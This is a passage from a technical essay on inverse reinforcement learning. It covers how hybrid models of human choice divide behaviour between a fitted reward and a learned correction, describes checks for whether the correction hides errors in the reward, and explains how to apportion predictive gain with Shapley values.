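Statisticians met this problem when they fitted simulations of physical systems. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed a method that estimates a simulator's unknown parameters while correcting for the simulator's flaws. The method models an observation as the sum of the simulator's output, a model discrepancy and measurement noise. The discrepancy is an unknown smooth function, which they model as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The simulator's parameters correspond to the reward, and the discrepancy corresponds to the learned correction.

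Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, warned that the discrepancy is confounded with the parameters. Their example is a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work is βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. Friction makes the real output 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the simulator's line as effort increases. Without a discrepancy term, more data only make the modeler more confident in a wrong estimate of β. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, reports that with unlimited data the estimate is 0.605 if the observations cover efforts from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 for efforts from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6.

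The smallest-correction rule would also give those figures, because the least-squares line minimizes the average squared discrepancy. For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the rule underestimates the machine's efficiency by 13%.

Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy improved the predictions. At an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, they became more accurate as observations accumulated. At an effort of 6, outside that range, more observations did not help. The range of plausible values for β became much wider but still did not include 0.65. O'Hagan explains that "for any θ, there is a δ(x) to match reality perfectly," where θ stands for the parameters and δ for the discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) likewise describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction.

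In the machine example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used knowledge about friction to constrain the discrepancy. They required it to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downward at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They report that they recovered the true parameter only with realistic assumptions of this kind. Modelers of human choice rarely know as much about the shape of a habit's effect on choices.

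Later methods define the parameter more precisely. *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) observes that the standard method leaves the parameter undefined. Plumlee's method requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, meaning uncorrelated with the effect of a small change in the parameters. For the driver, a small change in the weight on time saved changes the score in proportion to x₁, so the correction must be uncorrelated with x₁, which again gives a weight of 1.5. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to discrepancies inside a simulator, which are much like a correction inside the reward. The paper aims for a simulator that gives meaningful predictions without its correction, and orthogonality serves that aim well. The weight of 1.5 is the best one for predicting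 the driver's scores from time saved alone, but it is still not what the driver thinks an hour is worth.

In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) apply the smallest-correction rule to neural networks. Their method, APHYNITY, writes the law of motion as F = F_p + F_a, where F_p comes from a known family of equations and F_a is a network. They note that this split is not unique, since F_a could account for everything, so they choose the F_a with the smallest norm (a measure of its overall size) that fits the data. They prove that the resulting split is unique if every possible law of motion has a single nearest member in the known family, as it does when the family is a closed convex set and distance is based on the average squared difference. F_p is then that nearest member, but the theorem does not guarantee that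 it is the true one.

In their simulations it came close. Yin and colleagues left a term out of the equations for three systems and compared the estimated parameters with the known values:

| System | Parameter error without a network | Parameter error with the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion of two substances | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Damped wave | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Damped pendulum | 13.2% | 4.0% |

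For the two substances, a network trained without the rule left an error of 6.4%, so the rule itself helped.

The pendulum shows why the rule can succeed. The known equation contains a force proportional to the sine of the angle, and the missing term is friction, which is proportional to speed. Over a full swing these two are almost uncorrelated, because the pendulum passes through each angle once in each direction. Adjusting the known equation therefore accounts for little of the friction. If the missing force had been proportional to the sine of the angle, the fit would have attributed all of it to the pendulum's natural frequency. In human behavior, what people want is often correlated with what a modeler leaves out. For example, fast roads are smoother, expensive products are better made, and familiar routes were often the best to begin with.

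### Assumptions that make the answer unique

To get a unique answer, the modeler needs information beyond the choices used to fit the model, such as an independent measurement of the prior. Suppose that, when both buttons carry the same prize, 70% of people press left. The correction is then ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.847, and the remaining 0.539 of the log-odds is the difference in reward. If the modeler knows only that between 50% and 70% would press left, the reward difference is between 0.539 and 1.386, so people still prefer the left prize. In a sequence of choices, the modeler also needs an anchor action or something similar to remove shaping. This approach assumes that the tendency to press left is equally strong whether or not the prizes differ.

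Comparing behavior across environments can also help separate reward from the prior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, if the prior is known and uniform, the policies from two environments with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant. The environments must have different discount rates or different consequences of actions, and must differ enough that no change in state values could explain both policies. If the prior is unknown but the same in both environments, the theorem gives only the sum r + λ ln τ, the reward of the equivalent softened planner. The modeler can still choose any differences in reward between the actions in a state and adjust the prior to compensate.

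One more assumption separates the sum. If the reward depends only on the state, and not on the action, then all the differences between actions in the sum come from the prior. Writing u(s, a) for the sum, the reward is

r(s) = λ ln Σ_a exp(u(s, a)/λ)

up to the same constant, because the prior's probabilities add up to 1. In the example of the two buttons, the prizes are the states and the swap creates the other environment. If 80% press left before the swap and 60% after it, the log-odds are 1.386 and 0.405. Half their difference, 0.490, is the preference for the prize that was originally on the left, and half their sum, 0.896, is the correction for the left button.

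The environments also need to differ substantially, or small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the estimated reward. Suppose that, instead of swapping the prizes, the experimenter gives people a known 10% chance of receiving the other button's prize. The log-odds then change by a tenth as much as they do with the full swap. With 1,000 choices in each condition, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 0.05 with the full swap, but about 0.55 with the weaker change, which is larger than the true reward difference.

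Giving the reward and the correction separate inputs, as the learning logit does, can make the answer unique within a single environment. Suppose two versions of such a model, βx + f(q) and β′x + f′(q), give the same scores throughout the data. Then (β − β′)x = f′(q) − f(q). The right-hand side depends only on q, so if x varies while q is fixed, β must equal β′. In the driver example, the network would receive smoothness but not time saved. Roads of equal smoothness save different amounts of time, so the only weight that fits is the true value of 1, whereas the smallest-correction rule gave 1.5.

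That result depends on the modeler assigning each variable correctly to the reward or the network. If drivers also choose fast roads out of a habit worth 0.3x₁, the network cannot represent the habit, and the weight on time saved becomes 1.3 with no loss of fit. The method also fails when the network's inputs determine the reward's inputs. If every road of a given type has the same speed limit, a network that receives the road type can reproduce any effect of the limit, so the weight on the limit is again arbitrary.

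## Testing whether the correction hides an error in the reward

A modeler who has no independent measure of people's habits can still look for signs that the correction has absorbed something people want. The easiest checks require only refitting the model or examining its correction. The hardest require new data on how people behave when conditions change, but they give the strongest evidence.

### Enlarging the correction

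The modeler starts with the plain planner and refits the model several times, giving the correction more freedom each time. If a reward weight shrinks or changes sign across these fits, as the weight on speed did in the Tokyo study, it may have been a proxy for something the reward leaves out.

Relaxing a squared penalty is the easiest way to do this, but it often reveals nothing. At the walker's first corner, a penalized correction stays at zero however light the penalty is, so the fitted reward for the noisy block doesn't change, even though that reward includes her old habit. In the example of the driver who likes smooth roads, the overstated weight on time saved doesn't change either.

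The modeler can learn more by starting the network with no inputs and then adding the variables that the reward omits, one group at a time. In the Swissmetro data, the estimated value of an hour of travel fell by almost half between the plain logit and the best learning logit. Such a change suggests that the earlier weights had absorbed part of the effect of the new inputs.

Weights can also move for other reasons. They tend to grow together as the network explains behavior that had looked random, so the modeler should compare their ratios. If an added input determines a reward feature, as the type of road may determine its speed limit, the network can account for a genuine preference in place of the reward. Training is partly random, so a change in the weights is weak evidence unless it recurs with different random starts and different samples of people. The new input may also describe a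 routine, such as how often someone has driven a road before. In that case, the old weight was wrong, but the reward was not missing anything people want.

### Regressing the correction on what the reward omits

The modeler can also examine the correction directly. In each held-out situation, the modeler records the correction for every available action and subtracts their average. The modeler then regresses the results on outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as tolls, scenery or crowding. The regression should also include signs of routine, such as an option's position on the screen or the person's choice the day before. If the omitted outcomes explain much of the correction, the reward is probably missing a term for them.

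The regression should also include the features already in the reward. For the driver, regressing the correction on smoothness alone gives a coefficient of 0.75. Including time saved changes the smoothness coefficient to 1, which is the driver's true weight on smoothness, and gives time saved a coefficient of −0.5. Adding −0.5 to the fitted weight of 1.5 gives the true weight on time saved, which is 1.

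A clean result against the included features alone proves nothing, because the smallest-correction rule guarantees it.

The check can miss a preference that nobody measured, and it can wrongly suggest an error in the reward when outcomes and routines are correlated. For example, someone may take the scenic road because she likes it or because she took it yesterday. In situations that people rarely encounter, the correction depends more on the penalty than on anyone's choices, so common situations should count for more. A wrong assumption about planning can produce the same pattern as a preference missing from the reward. If people plan two steps ahead and the model plans ten, the correction has to cancel the value of distant outcomes, so it will vary with those outcomes even though the reward is complete.

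### Orthogonalization

Some statisticians forbid the overlap instead of looking for it. Their method, orthogonalization, prevents the correction from expressing anything that the reward could have expressed. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, does this after training. Let X hold the reward's features, β the fitted weights and u the fitted correction. The method regresses u on X and moves the result into the weights:

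α = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀu

β_new = β + α, u_new = u − Xα

The predictions do not change, because Xβ_new + u_new equals Xβ + u. The size of α shows how much of the structured part's effect the network had captured. In a model of US flight delays, this step hardly changed most effects, but it did change those of the scheduled departure and arrival times.

The earlier *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) applies the projection during training. Networks train on small batches of data, and if a batch has fewer observations than the reward has features, the projection leaves nothing for the correction to learn. On the Airfoil benchmark, an additive model without a network had a mean squared error of 119. Adding a network with the projection during training reduced this only to 113, while orthogonalizing after training reduced it to 6.

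Rügamer also simulated data with true weights between −2.5 and 2.5. Without orthogonalization, the typical error in the weights was above 1.5 in most settings, about as large as the average size of the weights. Estimates from both versions of the method were generally close to the true values.

With orthogonalization, two models that make the same predictions get the same reward weights, as long as there are more observations than features and no feature duplicates another. The method assigns to the reward every effect that the reward's features can express, so the weights are correct only if whatever else drives people's choices is uncorrelated with those features. For the driver, the method gives 1.5 again.

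The software paper *deepregression* (2021) explains that, with a linear term in the structured part, the ban stops the network from learning that linear effect, but not interactions. If rich people mind a high fare less, the correction can still contain that difference.

When the model includes a planner, moving an effect from a correction added after planning into the reward also changes the value of every earlier move. This changes the predictions, so the modeler has to refit the model.

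### Replacing the planner with a wrong one

A hybrid can predict well even when its planner contributes nothing. To test for this, the modeler replaces the planner's scores with uninformative ones, retrains the correction from scratch, and compares the held-out log-likelihoods. Shuffling the scores among situations works well because each choice then receives scores computed for a different situation. If the hybrid predicts just as well as before, the planner wasn't improving the predictions, so they are not evidence for the fitted reward.

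Reversing the reward is a poor substitute for shuffling it, because a network can learn to undo the reversal, as the correction did in the robot experiments of Cao and colleagues. Retraining the correction after the shuffle is also essential, because a correction fitted to the old scores will do badly with new ones even if a network could easily have replaced the planner.

In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) ran a thorough version of this control on models that predict daily river flow in 669 British river basins. Their process model, the Simple Hydrological Model, routes rain and melted snow through connected stores of water, such as the soil and the groundwater. In their hybrid model, a recurrent neural network took the weather and the basin's characteristics as input and reset the process model's parameters every day. They trained on data from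 1980 to 1997 and tested on data from 1998 to 2008.

They then replaced the process model with two worse ones. One was a single bucket that fills with rain and drains. The other, which they named NonSense, sent all the water through the stores in an implausible order, with the soil last. The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always predicting the basin's average flow.

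| Process model | Alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hydrological Model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The network alone scored 0.87. When combined with the network, the single bucket did slightly better than the full process model, and even the NonSense hybrid beat the Simple Hydrological Model alone in 60% of basins. Choosing among the three process models by the accuracy of their hybrids would therefore favor the bucket, which represents almost none of the hydrology. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against selecting a model this way.

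They also compared each hybrid's internal soil moisture with estimates that were not used in training. The median correlations were 0.86 for the full model, 0.82 for the bucket and 0.85 for NonSense. Soil moisture depends so strongly on rain and evaporation, which were inputs to all three models, that even a nonsensical structure tracked it. A plausible internal variable is therefore weak evidence that a model's structure is right.

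The day-to-day movement of the parameters was more revealing, since they would stay constant in a perfect process model. In one basin they followed the seasons, but in another, where the network had raised the efficiency from 0.73 to 0.90, they jumped rapidly. A modeler of human choice can look for similar jumps in the correction, because one that changes sharply between similar situations is probably compensating for something. The comparison is not exact, because this network reset the process model's parameters rather than adding a term to its output. The closest counterpart would be a network that chose new reward weights for every decision.

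If the wrong planner does lower the log-likelihood, the original planner was supplying information, but not necessarily through its reward. Any planner with a correct map can identify which streets lead to the destination, whatever its reward. To test the reward separately, the modeler can keep the map and shuffle the reward weights among the features. The result also depends on the amount of data, since a network that cannot replace the planner after training on 1,000 choices may be able to after training on a million.

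### Planting an error

A simulation can show how far to trust these checks on a particular data set. The modeler invents a reward and simulates people who choose according to it, with some habit and randomness, in the situations that the real people faced. The modeler then deletes one feature from the reward, fits the hybrid to the simulated choices, and measures its held-out log-likelihood and the accuracy of its reward weights. If the log-likelihood is as high as with the complete reward but the weights are far off, a high log-likelihood on the real data is no evidence that the reward is right.

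Using the real situations matters because the damage from deleting a feature depends on how that feature varies with those that remain. If smoothness were unrelated to speed, the hybrid would recover the driver's value of time even without a term for smoothness. A simulation with independently drawn features would therefore make almost any method look safe.

Planting other kinds of error can also show whether the checks wrongly flag them as reward errors. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver with a known reward and limited attention. On a small grid, the driver earns 100 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice makes the car slip sideways with a probability of 0.4, but the driver tends to overlook it and plan as if the road were dry.

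The researchers then fitted an ordinary reward-based planner, which assumes full attention, to 100 of the driver's trips. They gave it the true reward plus an adjustable reward for driving on ice, so it could represent the driver's inattention only as a preference for ice. They also fitted the discount rate and two kinds of randomness. Even the best fit was poor, driving more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missing the goal. The original driver used two icy patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted model used the first and largely avoided the second.

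In this case, a planning error left a visible misfit that a modest change to the reward could not remove. A neural correction would have hidden more of the misfit. A flexible enough correction can match how often the driver makes each move from each square, and the problem would then no longer show up in the log-likelihood of single moves.

A modeler can plant only the errors they think of. If the simulated people plan exactly as the model assumes, the simulation doesn't test what happens when real people plan differently.

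### Changing the environment or the incentives

The strongest check is to change the outcomes of actions and see how the correction affects the model's predictions. The modeler fits the model under the old conditions, freezes it, and scores it on choices made under the new conditions, with and without the correction.

Suppose a hybrid fitted to choices between the two buttons has split the log-odds of 1.386 into a reward difference of 0.5 for the prize on the left and a correction of 0.886 for the left button. Then the prizes swap places. If the correction represents a habit of pressing left, people will press left 60% of the time. If it reflects an additional liking for the prize that used to be on the left, they will press left 20% of the time. The table gives the log-likelihood in nats per choice.

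| Model | Before the swap | After, if the correction was a habit | After, if it hid a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hybrid | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.83 |
| Reward alone | −0.57 | −0.77 | −0.57 |

Before the swap the whole hybrid predicts better in either case. Afterwards, the reward alone predicts better if the correction was hiding a preference.

This comparison works because the correction was tied to the button. If the network's input includes which prize is behind each button, its correction can move with the prize, and the hybrid will still predict well despite the error in its reward. The modeler should therefore also refit the correction to the new choices with the reward frozen. The refitted correction suggests a reward error if it follows the outcomes, and habit if it stays with a position or a routine.

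People may need time to notice a change, and until they do, choices driven by preference look like habit. A change can also disrupt a habit by making people stop and think. Measuring choices soon after the change and again some weeks later helps separate these effects.

The new conditions must also differ from the old ones in the right ways. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learned reward transfers if the effects of actions in the training environments are linearly independent, even when the data do not fully identify the reward. Roughly, this means that the effects in one environment cannot be a weighted sum of the effects in the others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the objective, the reward learned from them transfers about as well as their own behavior does, apart from the usual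 estimation error. Successful transfer is thus evidence about what people pursue, but it cannot reveal a mistake they make in every environment.

An experimenter can also set the reward by paying people for particular outcomes, fit the correction with the reward fixed at its true value, and then apply that correction to a task where the reward is unknown. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extend this idea by training a network on tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behavior. Their method needs no theory of how people plan, and it came close to the best possible performance on an existing benchmark of flawed behavior. But it requires people to behave in the new task as they did in the training tasks, and someone with years of practice on one route may not behave like a paid volunteer on an unfamiliar one.

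### Letting the reward drive

The reward can also be tested alone in familiar conditions, if the planner acts for itself instead of predicting one human choice at a time. The planner's small errors then add up and lead it into situations that people avoid. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) did this with a driver model from earlier work on self-driving cars. The model's reward had four terms, for keeping a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

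They found 5,581 moves into the left lane in drone recordings of German highways and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit separate weights to each. The fitting succeeded for 3,279 of them. Each fitted model then drove in the scene its weights came from, with perfect knowledge of where the other cars would go. Every human in these scenes had changed lanes safely.

| What the fitted model did | Share of models |
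|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even the models that changed lanes crossed the line, on average, only a little over two seconds before they would have hit the car ahead, compared with about five seconds for the humans.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the shape of the collision term, which penalized being within a fixed distance of another car. People changing lanes often come within that distance safely because the cars are moving at similar speeds. The fit could match this behavior only by giving collision avoidance a low weight, and the resulting model stayed in its lane and ran into the car ahead. The researchers suggest basing the term on time to collision instead of distance.

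A correction trained on the same scenes could have predicted the lane changes and left that low weight unchanged. Average distance from the human's path would not have reliably revealed the problem, since a predicted path can stay close to the human's and still pass through another car.

In 97% of the failed fits, the fitting procedure was apparently moving toward a weight that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. A weight with such an absurd sign indicates that the reward, the planner or both are wrong. Here the planner was also suspect because it looked only a fifth of a second ahead. Whatever the weights, it could not account for the benefit of moving into a slow lane now to pass a truck later.

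### Varying the planner

Because planning errors can look like reward errors in all these checks, the modeler should repeat them with different planners. The planner might look anywhere from one to many steps ahead, discount the future more steeply, or ignore some objects. If the correction shrinks under a new planner while the reward weights keep their ratios, the correction was probably compensating for errors in the old planner. If the weights change substantially between planners, the estimated reward depends on an assumption about planning that the modeler has to defend separately.

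Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, using two video tasks in which 52 people crossed a road and 47 overtook on a highway. Their model contains several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the road-crossing task. A network sets the weight of each policy in each situation. The model's top-1 accuracy on held-out episodes was 64.7% for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard planner.

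The learned reward remained consistent with the one from the standard planner, so the improvement came from the way planning was modeled. Foresight may not explain all of the improvement, because a mixture of several policies is more flexible than a single policy, and each policy has its own learned estimate of what happens beyond its horizon. However, the inferred planning depths correlated with people's answers to questionnaires on anxiety and impulsivity, which is some independent evidence that the depths describe the person.

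A bias in planning can also be hard to estimate when it has little effect on behavior. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different attentional biases and recovered a tendency to ignore cones or ice more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias.

### How far a wrong planner distorts the reward

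Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how people act on their preferences will be fully accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It is therefore important to know how much harm the inaccuracy does. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can take a route past a nearby reward or aim for a better one further away. If she is short-sighted, she sees only the nearby reward and goes for it. A modeler who assumes long-range planning concludes that she values it nearly as much as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, treating biased people as noisily rational harmed reward inference much more than the biases did when the model included them.

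Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The first covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any data set and any assumed model of behavior, there is a possible person whose policy is as close as one likes to the model, for every reward and in every situation. Yet the reward inferred for that person is badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

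The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts except at the recorded actions. In the paper's example, people whose reward parameter is below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that their policy hardly differs from the model's overall, but a single action inside it is overwhelming evidence for a parameter below 0.001, which the model would not infer. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

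The encouraging theorem limits the average error:

E[(fitted weights − true weights)²] ≤ (2/c) D

D is the KL divergence of the assumed policy from the person's actual policy when both use the true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the log probabilities curve as the reward weights change. The theorem requires the log probabilities to be strongly concave in the weights, which roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person turn away from it. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

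The walker illustrates the theorem. Her true reward for the noisy block is −1.98, and the assumed planner leaves out her habit of going east. With the true reward, this planner goes east with probability 0.73, while she actually goes east 80% of the time, so D is 0.014 nats. Over the relevant range of weights, c is about 0.12, which gives a possible error of up to 0.48. Fitting the planner to her behavior gives a reward of −2.39, an actual error of 0.41. A very small divergence can therefore accompany a substantial reward error. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the maximum error requires reducing D to a quarter of its value.

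A small likelihood gap does not guarantee a small D. The plain planner with its fitted reward predicts the walker's choices perfectly, so its likelihood gap is zero, but D is not zero. Nobody can compute D without knowing the true reward.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on D for people with false beliefs about what their actions do and for people who discount the future too steeply. Both limits grow in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit for false beliefs allows a D of 10 nats when the beliefs are off by a total probability of only 0.01.

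Their experiments were more reassuring. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray or discounted the future too much. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. The reward error grew gradually with D in every case. The researchers then trained an imitation policy on landings by ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play toward this imitation policy, the reward error fell steadily. Each test involved a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and errors are harder to detect in a reward with many correlated features.

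Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how the theorem measures error. Weights of 1 and 100 on a single feature are far apart but rank all behavior identically, while weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but rank it in opposite orders. They also point out that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that nobody has established when its concavity condition holds. Using a distance based on how rewards rank policies, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of behavior can cause very large errors in the reward. This worst-case result is compatible with the experiments, which tested a few ordinary biases. A modeler therefore cannot assume that a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct reward, and the practical way to check for a given task is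 to run simulations with planted planning errors.

### What each result permits one to say

| Result | What it permits one to say about the reward |
|---|---|
| Weights stay the same as the penalty on the correction is relaxed | Nothing |
| Ratios of weights change when the network receives omitted variables | The earlier weights probably included part of those variables' effects |
| The correction varies with omitted outcomes | The reward may lack a term for them, unless a routine or a planning error explains the pattern |
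| The hybrid predicts as well with a shuffled planner | The predictions do not support the fitted reward |
| The hybrid predicts worse with a shuffled planner | The planner supplies information, but its reward may still be wrong |
| With a planted error, log-likelihood is high and the weights are wrong | High log-likelihood on similar data is no evidence for the reward |
| After a change, the correction follows outcomes under every planner tried | The reward is probably wrong |
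| After a change, the correction stays with a position or routine | The correction is probably habit, and the reward has passed a real test |

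## Dividing the predictive gain between the two parts

A hybrid whose reward has passed tests like these may still get most of its accuracy from the learned part. To find out what each part contributes, a modeler needs held-out scores for at least four models: a naive baseline, the planner alone, the learned part alone, and the hybrid. The models should use the same training, tuning and test data, and the modeler should tune each one separately.

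Deleting one part of a trained hybrid doesn't show how well the other part would predict if fitted alone, because each has adapted to the other. For example, the reward fitted with the walker's old habit as the prior predicts her choices badly once the prior is removed, whereas a planner fitted alone predicts them correctly.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the four models have these losses on held-out choices:

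| Model | Loss (nats per choice) |
|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 2.00 |
| Planner alone | 1.60 |
| Network alone | 1.40 |
| Hybrid | 1.30 |

The hybrid improves on the baseline by 0.70 nats. If the planner enters first, it accounts for 0.40 and the network adds the remaining 0.30. If the network enters first, it accounts for 0.60 and the planner adds only 0.10. Each part's contribution is 0.30 larger when it enters first because it then includes all of the overlap, the improvement that either part could make without the other.

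The overlap can also be negative. If the hybrid's loss were 0.90, the two parts together would gain 1.10 nats, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.40 and 0.60. That extra 0.10 would be credited to whichever part was added second.

Financial forecasters have a similar problem when they need to know which of several linked models caused an error. In an example from *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026), a firm predicts that it will sell 16 units at $2 each, for $32, but sells 10 at $1, for $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 error to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to volume and $10 to price. The results differ by $6, the product of the two errors ($1 times 6 units), which goes to whichever quantity the firm corrects first. Mei and Lin recommend averaging over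 all orders, which gives $13 for price and $9 for volume.

This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with p parts, the credit for part j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of parts that excludes j, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the improvement over the baseline of a model with only those parts. With two parts, each order counts for half, so the planner gets (0.40 + 0.10)/2 = 0.25 nats and the network gets (0.30 + 0.60)/2 = 0.45.

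A model with three parts (a planner, a prior and a correction) needs eight scores, and each additional part doubles that number. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that estimating so many scores also makes it hard to quantify the uncertainty of the result. Software can speed up the calculation for some models. For example, *qshap* (2026) takes the variance explained by a set of boosted decision trees and divides it among the trees' inputs.

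### What each figure answers

The planner's gain when it enters first measures how much it explains on its own. Like completeness, this gain depends on the baseline. With a better baseline that had a loss of 1.80, this gain would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 nats and the planner's share of the Shapley split from 36% to 30%, even with the same planner and network.

The gain from adding the planner last measures how much it improves predictions over imitation alone. This figure depends on the quality of the imitation policy but not on the baseline. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved the Maia chess networks' predictions even more when the players were rated higher than those the networks were trained on. Some of the extra gain may arise only because the networks imitated those players poorly.

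A planner that predicts poorly alone may still greatly improve a network's predictions. Plonsky and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their study of gambles that behavioral theory can improve machine-learning predictions even when the theory predicts poorly on its own. In other cases, a planner predicts well alone but adds nothing because the network has already learned everything the planner supplies.

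The Shapley average has no comparably clear interpretation. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make this criticism of using it to rank the inputs to a statistical model. Leaving an input out and refitting shows how much accuracy the model loses, but they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. They also see no obvious reason why the credits should add up to the total when inputs interact. They conclude that Shapley values require much more computation than leave-one-out scores and offer little beyond them. A hybrid with two parts requires little computation, but the other objections still apply.

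Verdinelli and Wasserman show that averaging over orders does not solve the problem of correlated inputs, although some researchers say it does. Suppose an outcome depends on only one input, and another input is an exact copy of it. Leaving out either one does not worsen the prediction, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, even though the copy has no effect on the outcome.

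The same can happen with a planner. Suppose the planner alone, the network alone and the hybrid all have a loss of 1.40 nats, against 2.00 for the baseline. The Shapley value gives the planner 0.30 of the 0.60 nats gained. These scores could arise because people plan as the model assumes and the network has learned to predict the resulting choices, or because people follow habits that happen to agree with good plans. No way of dividing the gain can show which explanation is right.

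*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses a Shapley split to study how the attributes of 14,000 invented people predict the answers a language model gives on their behalf. The paper cautions that the split describes the statistical structure of the predictable part of the answers, not a causal process inside the model. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) observes that researchers often apply the Shapley formula mechanically once they have chosen a measure of performance. A modeler who reports the average should therefore also report the four scores, so that readers can calculate each part's gain in both orders.

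### What published scores support

For chess players rated 1900, Jacob and colleagues' results support a gain of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy from adding search to the human prior. They give no comparable figure for adding search before the prior. Measuring that gain would require running the same search without the prior, tuning it separately and scoring its predictions of the same moves. Their Go test of programs with no human prior used different networks, so it can't supply the missing figure.

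Training the value network on human games also shifts credit toward the planner, because the gain from adding search to the imitation policy may include human judgment that the value network learned and the imitation policy missed. To measure this, a modeler could compare search using values learned from human games with search using values learned from self-play. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues scored search without a penalty, imitation, and the two combined. But the unpenalized search chose among actions that the imitation policy had proposed, so it was not a planner alone either.

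Carlson scored Maia-3 and the combined model but not the chess engine alone, so Matilda also lets us measure only the gain from adding search after Maia-3. The gambling competition that Plonsky and colleagues organized seems to supply three of the four scores, for a theory, an algorithm without theory and a hybrid, but different teams built the entries, so differences in score also reflect the teams' skill and effort.

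Two studies described earlier do provide all four scores. Wang and colleagues combined economic theories with neural networks, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues combined models of river flow with a neural network. The second study does not concern human behavior, but the arithmetic is the same. In the table, lower losses and higher efficiencies are better. The last two columns show the improvement from adding the economic theory or river-flow model. The efficiencies are medians across rivers, so their differences are approximate.

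| Data and measure | Baseline | Theory alone | Network alone | Both | Theory enters first | Theory enters last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky options, loss | 0.693 | 0.602 | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Delayed payments, loss | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.909 | 0.437 | 0.009 | 0.472 |
| River flow, full process model, efficiency | 0 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| River flow, NonSense model, efficiency | 0 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

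For risky options, prospect theory improves prediction little whether it is added first or last, and the Shapley average gives it 0.05 of the 0.35 nats. For delayed payments, the average gives hyperbolic discounting 0.24 of the 0.26 nats, or 94%, although the theory alone barely improves on guessing. The theory's share is this large because the network is overconfident, which makes the network's loss worse than guessing even though it picks the right option 71.2% of the time. If the network always gave the option it predicts a probability of 71.2%, its loss would be about 0.600. Adding the theory last would then reduce the loss by 0.16, and the theory's average share would fall to about a third.

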